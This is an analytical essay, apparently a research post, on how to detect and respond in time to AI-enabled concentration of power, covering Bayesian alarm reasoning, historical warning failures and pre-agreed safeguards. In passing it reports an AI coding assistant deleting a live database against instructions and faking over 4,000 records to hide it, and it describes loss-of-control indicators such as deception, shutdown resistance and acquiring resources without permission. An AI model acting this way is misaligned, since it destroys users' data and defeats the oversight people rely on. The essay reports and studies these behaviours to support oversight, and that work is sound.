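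These projects were also not designed to detect people abusing their power. Apollo is examining whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control, and Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Neither project would necessarily reveal an executive using an unreleased model against a political opponent.

Observers could track how long companies delay reports, how much they remove from them, and whether they renew contracts with evaluators who criticise them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Evaluators with this right could publish a short monthly statement confirming that they still had the agreed access. If a statement did not appear, readers would know to ask why, even if a secrecy order prevented the evaluators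 from explaining.

### Surveillance and information channels

AI could let a government cheaply analyse the messages, movements and payments of its critics. The number of arrests is a poor measure of this surveillance, because arrests may fall if people who know they are being watched stop criticising the government. The number of warrants could also understate it, because a government may not need a warrant for location data it buys from companies.

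Search records would be more useful. If police systems log every search, an auditor could calculate how often officers look up journalists, judges and opposition candidates compared with similar people in other jobs. If the two rates were once equal and the first rose to five times the second, that would need an explanation, though it might be an innocent one, such as a police investigation into threats against judges. But governments seldom give outsiders access to these logs, so the public usually has to rely on journalists and campaign groups, who are likely targets of the surveillance.

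The powerful could also gain control of the channels through which people learn about abuses. In Hadshar's scenario, a proposed merger would give one company control of 60% of the computing capacity used for American AI. The president wants to block it, but official AI systems built on that company's technology forecast economic collapse if he does. People's personal AI advisers also argue that the merger is good for the country, and the proposal to block it is quietly dropped. Such a case might not be recorded as an abuse, in which case tracking how long abuses take to correct would give no warning.

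Researchers could test for this kind of bias by asking AI assistants about a proposed merger, then swapping the names of the companies. If an assistant favoured a merger by its maker but opposed an identical one by a rival, that would be evidence of bias. Researchers could repeat the test every month and compare assistants from different companies and countries, because assistants from a single country might all share a bias imposed by its government.

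Companies could recognise the researchers' accounts and give them more balanced answers, or block them. Volunteers could get around this by sharing answers from their own accounts. Old copies of open-weight models would also provide a fixed comparison, because their makers can't alter copies that others have downloaded.

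## How much an alarm should be believed

Suppose courts start taking months to reverse abuses they used to reverse in weeks, and the delay crosses a threshold analysts chose beforehand, setting off an alarm. The probability that someone is taking over the country depends on how likely a takeover was before the alarm and how often the same alarm goes off for other reasons.

### What one alarm is worth

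If a country has a 1% chance each year of a takeover that ends in extreme power concentration, 10,000 country-years would include about 100 takeovers. An indicator with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% would raise an alarm before 80 of them, and also in 990 of the 9,900 country-years without a takeover. Only 80 of the 1,070 alarms would be correct, so an alarm would raise the probability of a takeover from 1% to about 7.5%.

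If b is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives

P(takeover | alarm) = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

The calculation is simpler in odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of a takeover by the likelihood ratio, h/f, which is 8 here. Odds of 1 to 99 become 8 to 99, or a probability of 7.5%. An alarm from a second, independent indicator of the same quality multiplies the odds by 8 again, which makes them 64 to 99, or about 39%. A third would bring the probability to 84%.

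| Base rate per year | No alarm | One alarm | Two independent alarms | Two alarms that measure the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.8% | 6% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 7.5% | 39% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 30% | 77% | 30% |

A base rate of 5% a year implies a 64% chance of a takeover within 20 years, while 0.1% a year implies 2%. Even if two people who hold these views agree completely about the quality of the indicators, after two independent alarms the one who holds the higher base rate should think a takeover probable, and the other should still think it unlikely.

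### When two alarms are really one

The 39% figure is correct only if the indicators are independent given the outcome. This means that among countries heading for a takeover, an alarm from one indicator doesn't make an alarm from the other more likely, and the same is true among countries that aren't.

Real indicators usually fall between independence and duplication. Suppose that when the first indicator gives a false alarm, the second does too half the time, perhaps because both rely on the same experts. When the first correctly warns of a takeover, the second also gives an alarm 90% of the time. The second alarm then multiplies the odds of a takeover by only 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and the probability rises from 7.5% to about 13%.

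An innocent common cause can have the same effect. A war could lead a democratic government to expand surveillance, buy more military AI and bypass slow procedures, setting off three alarms in a month.

A warning system with many indicators can raise frequent false alarms even if each indicator rarely does. The KGB had this problem in the 1980s with Project RYaN, its system for detecting preparations for a Western nuclear attack. *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer) describes the project using East German files. KGB officers watched blood banks, the White House car park, and the heads of churches and banks, among other things, and their list of indicators eventually reached 292. If each had a 1% chance of a false alarm in any month, independently of the others, there would be about three false alarms in an average month, and only one month in 19 would have none.

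In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The exercise and the wider manoeuvres around it included a large airlift of American troops, protective gear against chemical weapons and new communications procedures, all of which matched indicators in the catalogue. Anyone who counted these as independent evidence would have greatly overestimated the danger. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders took the exercise.

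The reports also depended on what Moscow already feared. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, officers abroad had to report alarming signs even if they doubted them, and headquarters responded to the reports by demanding more. The KGB also abandoned proper tradecraft when it collected these warnings, according to a CIA history (1997). More data did not solve the problem, although the Soviet warning model used "over 40,000 weighted elements", according to a declassified American report quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*.

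Many of the individual indicators were sensible, and the KGB used them to find the aircraft from which an American president would have commanded a nuclear war. The mistake is to add up many signs without asking what else could produce them together. For AI-enabled power concentration, three alarms about chip ownership would be weaker evidence than one alarm each about chip ownership, the number of people who must approve a military order, and the courts. The second set covers different parts of the definition and comes from different sources, though a war could still affect all three.

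### Why nobody knows the inputs

The 1%, 80% and 10% are assumptions. The closest thing to a base rate is a guess such as Tom Davidson's, which puts the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10% over 30 years. If that risk were spread evenly, it would be about 0.35% a year, and an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 8 would raise it to 2.7%. The actual risk would vary over time with what AI can do. A coup in one country also may not be irreversible.

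With no past cases, analysts have to base the hit rate on indicators of other events. The business red zone for banking crises had a hit rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 11%, so an alarm with those rates would raise a probability from 1% to 3.5%. The Political Instability Task Force's model had a hit rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 19% in its worldwide test, which would raise the probability from 1% to 4.4%. Both were developed using many past events, so an untested indicator for AI would probably do worse.

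False alarms are easier to count, but AI could change how often they happen. Few governments today give AI most of their office work, but in ten years this may be ordinary, and an alarm based on it would go off almost everywhere. AI could also lower the hit rate of older signs. A leader who planned to use the army illegally once had reason to replace disloyal generals first, which outsiders could see, but a leader with an automated army might not need to.

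If the base rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, the hit rate from 40% to 90% and the false alarm rate from 2% to 20%, the probability after one alarm could be anywhere from 0.2% to 70%. That range is too wide to justify quoting a single figure as the chance that an alarm is correct. The formula is still useful for finding out what people disagree about. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon "a warning shot". Someone who thinks such a dispute is twice as likely in a country heading for extreme power concentration as in any other should raise a 1% estimate to only 2%. To raise the estimate to 50%, they would have to think such a dispute is 99 times as likely.

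### Indications and warning

Intelligence agencies have long had to watch for events that have never happened. Using a method known as indications and warning, they work out what an enemy would have to do before an attack, then look for evidence of each step. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, applies this method to AI. It uses "indicator" for a behaviour to watch for and "indication" for evidence that the behaviour has occurred.

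One set of seven warning indicators is about AI escaping human control, not people using AI to seize power. The indicators include deception, resistance to shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. Their developers chose them using four closed meetings of experts, interviews and two crisis simulations. They also define warning levels from 0, where nobody has observed any of these behaviours, to 5, where control has failed and corrective measures don't work. They decline to say which level applies today.

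The same evidence can count more than once toward a level. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database against instructions, then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat this as evidence of deception, self-preservation and scheming. One of the criteria for Level 3 is that two indicators appear in one system, so a single incident could apparently raise the level because it fits several overlapping descriptions.

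The method is attractive mainly because analysts can partly replace past cases with logic. Anyone who wants to use an automated army illegally must first be able to give it orders that nobody else can block. If every military takeover requires that step, and outsiders can observe it, the hit rate for such takeovers must be high. Analysts can't deduce the false alarm rate this way, because a government might also remove the requirement for a second approval to respond faster to missiles. They would have to count how often governments do that for ordinary reasons.

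Long use by intelligence agencies is weak evidence that a method works. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce) found that the agencies do not systematically evaluate such techniques. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list possible explanations and look for evidence against each. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) notes that agencies recommended it without rigorous tests. Dhami et al. (2019) point out that its results depart from Bayes' theorem when some explanations start out much more likely than others. This is a serious flaw when the event is rare. An analyst who gave "takeover" and "no takeover" equal chances before our example alarm would then put the chance of a takeover at 89% instead of 7.5%.

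### Canaries

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose a way to choose which advances in AI to watch. Experts list the milestones on the way to some important event, then draw a map with an arrow from each milestone to those it makes possible. The milestones to watch, called "canaries", are those with many outgoing arrows and bottlenecks that progress has to pass through.

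One illustration is the manipulation of voters. Researchers would ask people who run online influence campaigns what limits them. Suppose these people say that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. Experts in language and machine learning would then map the skills a convincing bot needs, and might choose the ability to recognise emotions in text as a canary, or early warning sign.

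A similar map for power concentration might give automated AI research a prominent place. It could help a company pull ahead of its rivals, reduce the number of employees who could object, and make it easier to give AI systems the secret loyalties that Forethought describes. It would therefore be more useful to monitor than an advance with only one of these effects. Later alarms about the company's lead and shrinking staff would partly result from the same automation, so analysts shouldn't treat them as independent.

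Nobody has shown that the method predicts anything. Cremer and Whittlestone used it to look for canaries, or early warning signs, of AI that matches an average adult at economically useful tasks. They interviewed 25 experts but drew the map of milestones themselves, and they call it far from definitive. They say that only trials can show how accurate the method is. They also acknowledge that AI could progress too fast after a canary to leave time for a response, and that a good map could help developers reach the milestones sooner. Given the uncertainty, they would rather watch some false canaries than miss an important one.

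### Forecasting questions

Another approach is to turn each possible sign into a question with a deadline and a rule for settling the answer. For example, the question could be whether a named auditor will report by the end of 2029 that one official acting alone can change a military AI system's instructions, rather than whether the army will become too dependent on AI, which is too vague.

Forecasters can then estimate how much each answer would change their minds. Suppose they put the chance of extreme power concentration by 2050 at 5%. They think there is a 20% chance that the auditor will report this, which would raise their estimate to 13%. Otherwise, their estimate would fall to 3%. On average, the answer would move their estimate by 3.2 percentage points. A more dramatic sign that would raise their estimate to 30%, but has only a 1% chance of appearing, would move it by an average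 of 0.5 points. Asking about the auditor's report is therefore more useful, even though the report would be less alarming.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method of this kind on the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They interviewed AI experts to find short-term questions whose answers would help forecast that risk. Eight superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, then judged the questions. By their judgments, the questions due to be settled in 2030 were on average about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has since opened four of the best questions to the public, along with the extinction question.

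This is evidence that careful interviews produce questions forecasters find more informative, but it doesn't show that the forecasters are right about what the answers would mean, since the outcome is decades away. People who disagree about the risk also want different evidence. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that worried forecasters cared most about research on making AI do what people intend, while sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm. A list of indicators chosen only by worried people might not persuade sceptics even if every alarm went off.

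Forecasters have tended to expect slower AI progress than occurred. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines predictions that 169 superforecasters and specialists made in 2022. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on three tests of language models, specialists had given a 21% to 44% chance to the scores that models reached, and superforecasters 7% to 20%. Forecasters who make the same mistake about military or research automation would set the base rate too low and then give too little weight to an alarm.

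### Hiding the evidence

People who are seizing power, unlike lakes and beehives, try to deceive observers, and they learn from warnings they have seen. In 1995 American analysts noticed from satellite images that India was preparing a nuclear test. Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, recounts how the American ambassador persuaded the Indian government to stop by showing it the images. Sharing them also showed India which signs the analysts relied on.

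When India prepared again in 1998, it avoided those signs. Crews worked at night and returned heavy vehicles to their usual parking places by dawn. Scientists travelled under false names and wore military uniforms at the site. To draw American attention elsewhere, India also made activity at a missile range over a thousand miles away look like preparation for a test, and American satellites reportedly concentrated on the range. The three explosions on 11 May surprised the American government.

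Concealment was only one reason India's nuclear tests came as a surprise. The National Security Archive says that satellite images could have given a warning, but nobody analysed them in time. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) argues that analysts should have paid more attention because the new government had openly committed itself to nuclear weapons. The party had campaigned on that commitment, so it would have been harder to hide than physical evidence such as a truck.

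If plotters hide well enough to cut the hit rate in the calculation from 80% to 20%, an alarm raises the estimated risk from 1% to only 2%. The absence of an alarm then provides almost no reassurance, because it lowers the estimate to only 0.9%, rather than 0.2%. Decoys like the one at the missile range raise the false alarm rate. A government could also set off false alarms about its opponents, for example by leaking forged evidence that a rival party has secret access to an AI model.

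### What it costs to fake a good reading

Even people with no plan to seize power have a reason to manipulate a measure if a bad reading triggers an investigation. Suppose regulators announce that they will investigate any developer whose share of computing capacity passes 50%. A developer with 60% could divide its chips equally among three companies that it secretly controls. Each would have 20%, and together they would add 1,200 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index instead of 3,600.

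An indicator deserves more trust if a false reading is hard to produce. The ratings below are judgements, since nobody seems to have measured how hard that is.

| Indicator | How someone could make it look safe | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules for an AI system's behaviour | Use different rules in private | Very low |
| An AI model's refusal rate in a known test | Train the model on the test | Low |
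| Market shares | Hide common ownership behind several companies | Low to moderate |
| Number of people who must approve a military order | Appoint loyal people who approve everything | Moderate, because any of them might talk |
| Total computing capacity | Hide data centres, chip purchases and electricity use | High |
| Outsiders' power to block orders, which they regularly use | Let them block orders that matter | Very high |

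Letting a court or legislature block important orders is hard to fake, because a ruler who does so gives up some power. Suppose 60% of honest governments would accept such a check, but only 5% of those planning a takeover would. If the initial probability that a government is planning a takeover is 1%, acceptance lowers it to less than 0.1%, while refusal raises it only to about 2.3%, because many honest governments would refuse too. Acceptance is therefore better at identifying governments that are probably safe than refusal is at identifying dangerous ones. The evidence can also go out of date, since a ruler can accept a check this year and remove it next year.

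Being hard to hide isn't enough to make an indicator useful. A huge data centre is hard to hide, but observers can't tell from its size whether the owner is using it to design medicines or plan a coup.

Secret indicators would be harder to game, as India's second test suggests, but the public could not check an alarm or notice that officials had suppressed one. A compromise is to publish the main indicators and keep a few secret, with several independent organisations holding copies of the secret list. They could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of that list, a short code that anyone can later use to check that nobody has altered the list.

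### What a fair test would require

Researchers can't test an indicator on extreme power concentration, but they could test it on smaller events that should precede some forms of it. For example, they could try to predict which governments will continue a policy for at least 180 days after their highest court has ruled it illegal. They would need to register the following before collecting any results:

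- every indicator they will test, its data source and its alarm threshold;
- the countries or companies they will follow, including many where they expect no trouble;
- the event that counts as a hit, the period in which it must happen and who will decide whether it did;
- how they will treat missing data, since a government in trouble might stop publishing figures;
- how they will combine indicators that share a source or a cause;
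- the result that would lead them to abandon an indicator.

Researchers should register their indicators before testing them, because otherwise they could quietly drop the failures. If they tried 292 worthless indicators and each had a 5% chance of looking useful, about 15 would. They should also save the data as it stood at each date, because organisations such as V-Dem revise old scores. The people who judge the outcomes shouldn't know which countries had alarms. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) argues for combining forecasting methods with intelligence agencies' structured techniques, and a registered test could show whether the combination helps.

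The test should also compare the indicators with a simple baseline, such as predicting that governments that ignored court rulings last year will do so again, because an elaborate index that predicts no better than this would add nothing.

Exercises could measure how concealment affects detection. With the owners' permission, a team could try to assemble a large amount of computing capacity under false names while analysts looked for it. If the analysts usually found unhidden capacity but missed most of what the team hid, only the rate for hidden capacity should count as the hit rate for a secret takeover.

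Even a good result would leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose alarms preceded eight of ten events and occurred in 10 of 100 uneventful cases, the same rates as in the opening example. The 95% confidence interval would run from 44% to 97% for the hit rate and from 5% to 18% for the false alarm rate. Taking the least and most favourable ends of both, an alarm would raise a 1% risk to between 2.5% and 17%. To apply that range to extreme power concentration rather than the event in the test, researchers would still have to argue that the same signs would appear before a takeover by someone with much better AI than any government in the test had.

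## Whether a warning would come in time to act on

An alarm can be correct and still useless if nobody can respond before the damage is permanent. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, describe the purpose of intelligence warnings as giving policymakers as much time as possible to prepare a response. The time they actually get, the usable warning time, is

U = L − (m + g + a)

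The time left to spare after a warning is U = L − (m + g + a). The lead time, L, runs here from the moment an indicator crosses its alarm threshold, whether or not anyone has noticed, to the point of no return. The delays are m for measuring the change, g for agreeing what to do, and a for acting, including the time the action needs to take effect. If U is negative, the warning comes too late, even though the usual scoring would count it as a hit.

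### How long each step takes

V-Dem publishes its democracy scores each March for the previous calendar year. If a government captures a court, the change appears in the scores more than 14 months later if the capture happens in early January, but only about two and a half months later if it happens in late December. The average delay is about eight and a half months.

Agreement can take longer and achieve less than expected. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes a draft US order from May 2026 that would have given the government 90 days to review advanced AI models. President Trump delayed signing it after industry objected, and the version he signed in June allowed 30 days. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that major developers backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei in September to slow AI development,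 but policymakers were still struggling to agree.

Acting through the courts can take years. The US Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 for monopolising internet search. A judge ruled against the company in August 2024 and decided on remedies in September 2025, nearly five years after the case began. The government's case against Microsoft, which began in May 1998, took about four and a half years to reach a final settlement.

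Courts can move much faster when the question is narrow and urgent. In 1974 the US Supreme Court ordered President Nixon to hand over the White House tapes 16 days after hearing the case. But that order required one man to give up recordings, while breaking up a company's control of computing capacity would mean deciding who gets the chips, staff and contracts.

### Ten years or one

Suppose a government's checks erode steadily over ten years until nobody can restore them. In a second case, a company's AI improves so fast that the same change takes one year. An alarm that goes off 40% of the way to the point of no return gives 72 months' warning in the slow case and 7.2 months' in the fast one.

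Analysts use either yearly data with V-Dem's average delay or monthly data that arrive about six weeks after a change. The response is either a lawsuit, which takes six months to agree on and 58 months to reach a remedy, or a prepared measure, which takes three months in all. The table gives the usable warning time in months.

| Case and data | Lead time | Measuring delay | Usable time with a lawsuit | Usable time with a prepared measure |
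|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year erosion, yearly data | 72 | 8.5 | −0.5 | 60.5 |
| Ten-year erosion, monthly data | 72 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 67.5 |
| One-year surge, yearly data | 7.2 | 8.5 | −65.3 | −4.3 |
| One-year surge, monthly data | 7.2 | 1.5 | −58.3 | 2.7 |

In the slow case, the choice of response matters far more than the choice of data. Even with six years' notice, a lawsuit would barely finish in time. In the fast case, the prepared measure works only with monthly data, unless the alarm comes just before the end of a year.

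Collecting data more often gives more warning than lowering the alarm threshold. In the fast case, switching from yearly to monthly data adds seven months to the lead time, while halving the threshold to 20% would add 2.4 months and cause more false alarms. Waiting for a second reading to confirm the first takes another year with yearly data but only a month with monthly data.

These figures are for an indicator that changes steadily, such as the number of people who must cooperate to carry out an illegal order. A rise in variance or autocorrelation would take much longer to establish, and may not appear at all if the system's conditions change too fast.

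### How fast AI will change things

In November, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). This means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers without AI. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

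If they are right, V-Dem's data for 2027 will come out after the most important year is over. A lawsuit filed in December 2026 would reach a remedy in October 2031 if it took as long as the Google case.

The group's forecasts show how quickly an expected lead time can shrink. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's estimate for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made little further change in August. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and Lifland and Halstead's team calculated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below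 4%.

This evidence is limited because METR's estimate covers only one company, and METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. The AI 2027 scenario also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

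Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that the slower pace at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. Two of them had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. All three also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced.

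The time available to act on a warning depends heavily on whether whoever is seizing power needs other organisations to adopt AI first. An elected leader who wants an obedient automated army has to wait for the army to buy the systems, test them and reorganise around them. That could take years even if the software is ready, and outsiders could watch much of it happen. A company that uses an unreleased model for its own research, hacking or political strategy doesn't need to wait for anyone, so slow adoption offers less protection against it.

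If organisational change is the bottleneck, it slows courts and legislatures as well as armies, so the response to a warning would also be slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. By his account, AI went from barely being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading developers in four years, less time than the Google case took.

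But institutional delays can be shortened. Kapoor and his co-authors give the example of clinical trials, which may limit how quickly AI can deliver new medicines, and ask how to speed up testing. A legislature could likewise set deadlines for cases about the control of military AI, or appoint judges and technical experts before the first case arrives.

While the dispute is unsettled, planning for the fast case seems wiser, at least where preparation is cheap. Monthly data and a response prepared in advance would also work for a ten-year erosion, but yearly data and a lawsuit would be too slow for a one-year surge. This doesn't justify unlimited spending on speed, because the fast case may never happen.

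### When a weak alarm is enough

Meteorologists use a simple rule to decide when a forecast justifies a precaution, such as protecting an orchard from frost. If the precaution costs C and would avert a loss of A, and the probability of that loss is p, then acting is worthwhile on average when pA is greater than C, or

p > C / A

A precaution that costs one-fiftieth of the loss it would avert, perhaps an extra audit of military software, is worth taking if the probability of that loss is above 2%. In the earlier example of a takeover with a base rate of 1%, one alarm raised the probability to 7.5%, which would justify the audit even though the alarm is probably false. A drastic step that costs a quarter of the loss it would avert, such as shutting down a major AI company, has a threshold of 25%. It would take two independent alarms to justify that step, since together they raised the probability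 to 39%. For someone who starts from a base rate of 0.1%, one alarm would raise the probability to only 0.8%, too low to justify even the audit.

If the audit has only a one-in-four chance of finishing before the point of no return, it averts a quarter as much loss on average, so its threshold rises from 2% to 8%. The same 7.5% alarm would then no longer justify it. Faster data can therefore make a weak alarm worth acting on, even if the alarm is no more accurate.

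The rule also assumes officials must act now or never, but they can often wait for better information. Waiting a month for an inspector's report does little harm if they have five years of usable warning time, but could be disastrous if they have three weeks. People may also stop responding after repeated false alarms, and C should include that harm.

The rule works less well for permanent losses than for frequent, recoverable ones. A farmer who protects the orchard whenever the rule calls for it will come out ahead over many winters, but a society may get only one chance to prevent an irreversible takeover. And if the loss is treated as infinite, the threshold falls to zero, and the rule would call for any precaution after any alarm, however absurd.

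That conclusion fails once the precaution could itself cause a permanent loss. Let L now be the whole loss from an irreversible takeover, e the share of the risk that a response removes, and r the risk of such a takeover that the response adds. Acting is worthwhile when

p > (C/L + r) / e

An audit that costs 1% of L, halves the risk and adds no danger has a threshold of 2%, as before. An emergency law with the same cost and benefit, but a 5% chance of leading to a permanent dictatorship, has a threshold of 12%. If L grows without limit while the costs stay fixed, the audit's threshold falls to zero, but the law's falls only to 10%. So the permanence of the loss is a strong argument for harmless precautions and a much weaker one for dangerous ones.

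All these probabilities are invented, and nobody could measure r precisely. The formula still shows why calling the stakes infinite can't settle an argument about emergency powers, since the stakes are just as high if those powers go wrong.

### Agreeing before the alarm

Governments and companies can save time by deciding on a response before anyone knows whom it will affect. South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024, legislators got past the soldiers and police around the building and voted against it within about three hours. Yoon lifted it before dawn. Because the rule already existed, the legislators only had to agree on whether to use it.

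Proposals for AI are less developed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and government control over the pace of the most advanced development. He rejects a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and developers can build it safely.

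To limit self-improvement, Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps to build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026), though it may extend it. The wait applies to every new frontier model, so it starts without anyone having to agree that an alarm is genuine. A 60-day wait would also allow up to two monthly readings of other indicators, while a 14-day wait might not allow any.

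The extra time might still be modest. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's model. It found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If a 60-day wait delayed the one-year surge by the same four months, the usable warning time with monthly data and a prepared measure would rise from 2.7 months to nearly seven. This would be a large gain for a government that has prepared, but it would not help a government that plans to sue.

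Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. Amodei calls the wait a small first step. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei also says Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei describes this delay as "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic used some of the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems, so even a short delay can be useful.

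Anthropic's commitment is also limited to research on making future models more capable. During the 14 days, an executive could still use the new model to plan a political campaign or find weaknesses in a rival's computers without breaking the commitment. A wait designed to prevent power concentration would have to cover these uses too, or at least make them visible to outside evaluators.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, sets deadlines for building oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the dates agreed in December. By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, it should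 have minimum standards for internal controls, and an independent board committee should aim to have met to review compliance.

Three or four months from signing to a working auditor would be quick compared with a lawsuit. But these milestones don't specify what happens if the auditor finds a problem. The controls are also meant to stop models from doing unexpected things, so a model that faithfully helped its owner seize power might pass.

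A stronger agreement would name the evidence that triggers a response, the people who judge it, the response itself and when it ends. For example, a law could stop an army from buying more AI systems if two of three independent auditors found that one official could change the systems' instructions without a second person's approval. Purchases would resume once the army restored that requirement. Such a law would leave little to argue about after a warning, though politicians could still weaken it beforehand, as they did with the 90-day review.

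### Warnings as a pretext

A warning that someone is about to seize power could help someone else seize it. A president who claimed that an AI company was planning a coup could take over its data centres, put loyalists in charge of its models and arrest critics as accomplices. The president might even believe the warning. People who fear that a rival will gain total control have a reason to want to gain it first.

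Hitler's government used a warning this way in 1933. The day after a fire at the German parliament, it called the fire the start of a communist uprising and obtained a decree suspending civil liberties. The decree stayed in force until the end of Nazi rule. A safeguard prepared in advance works only if the people who must use it can meet and are willing to act. Germany's constitution let parliament revoke such decrees, much as South Korea's does with martial law, but the president had dissolved parliament four weeks earlier, and Hitler's coalition won a majority at the election a week later.

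Leaders who want emergency powers can find other excuses, such as terrorism or war, which limits how much danger warnings about AI add. But a warning about AI could justify taking direct control of the most capable models, which the other excuses usually don't. If the US government took command of the computing capacity that five American companies own, it would create much of the concentration that the indicators are meant to detect.

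A better reply is to choose responses that spread power. After an alarm, a legislature could require a second approval for military orders, give several auditors access to a company's internal models, or fund more investigators for the courts. None of these measures gives the president a new power, so r in the formula should be close to zero. These measures would also do little harm if the alarm were false.

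When someone does need new powers, the law can keep the people who raise the alarm separate from those who receive the powers. It can also make the powers expire after, say, 30 days unless the legislature votes to renew them, and let a court end them sooner. These limits depend on institutions that a would-be dictator may already have weakened.

The hardest case is a company weeks away from an irreversible takeover, when only the executive branch can act fast enough to stop it. Auditors and expiry dates may then be too slow, and the executive branch's intervention could create a different dictator. Preparing earlier makes a choice between these two dangers less likely, because an audit that begins with five years left can be slow and still finish in time.
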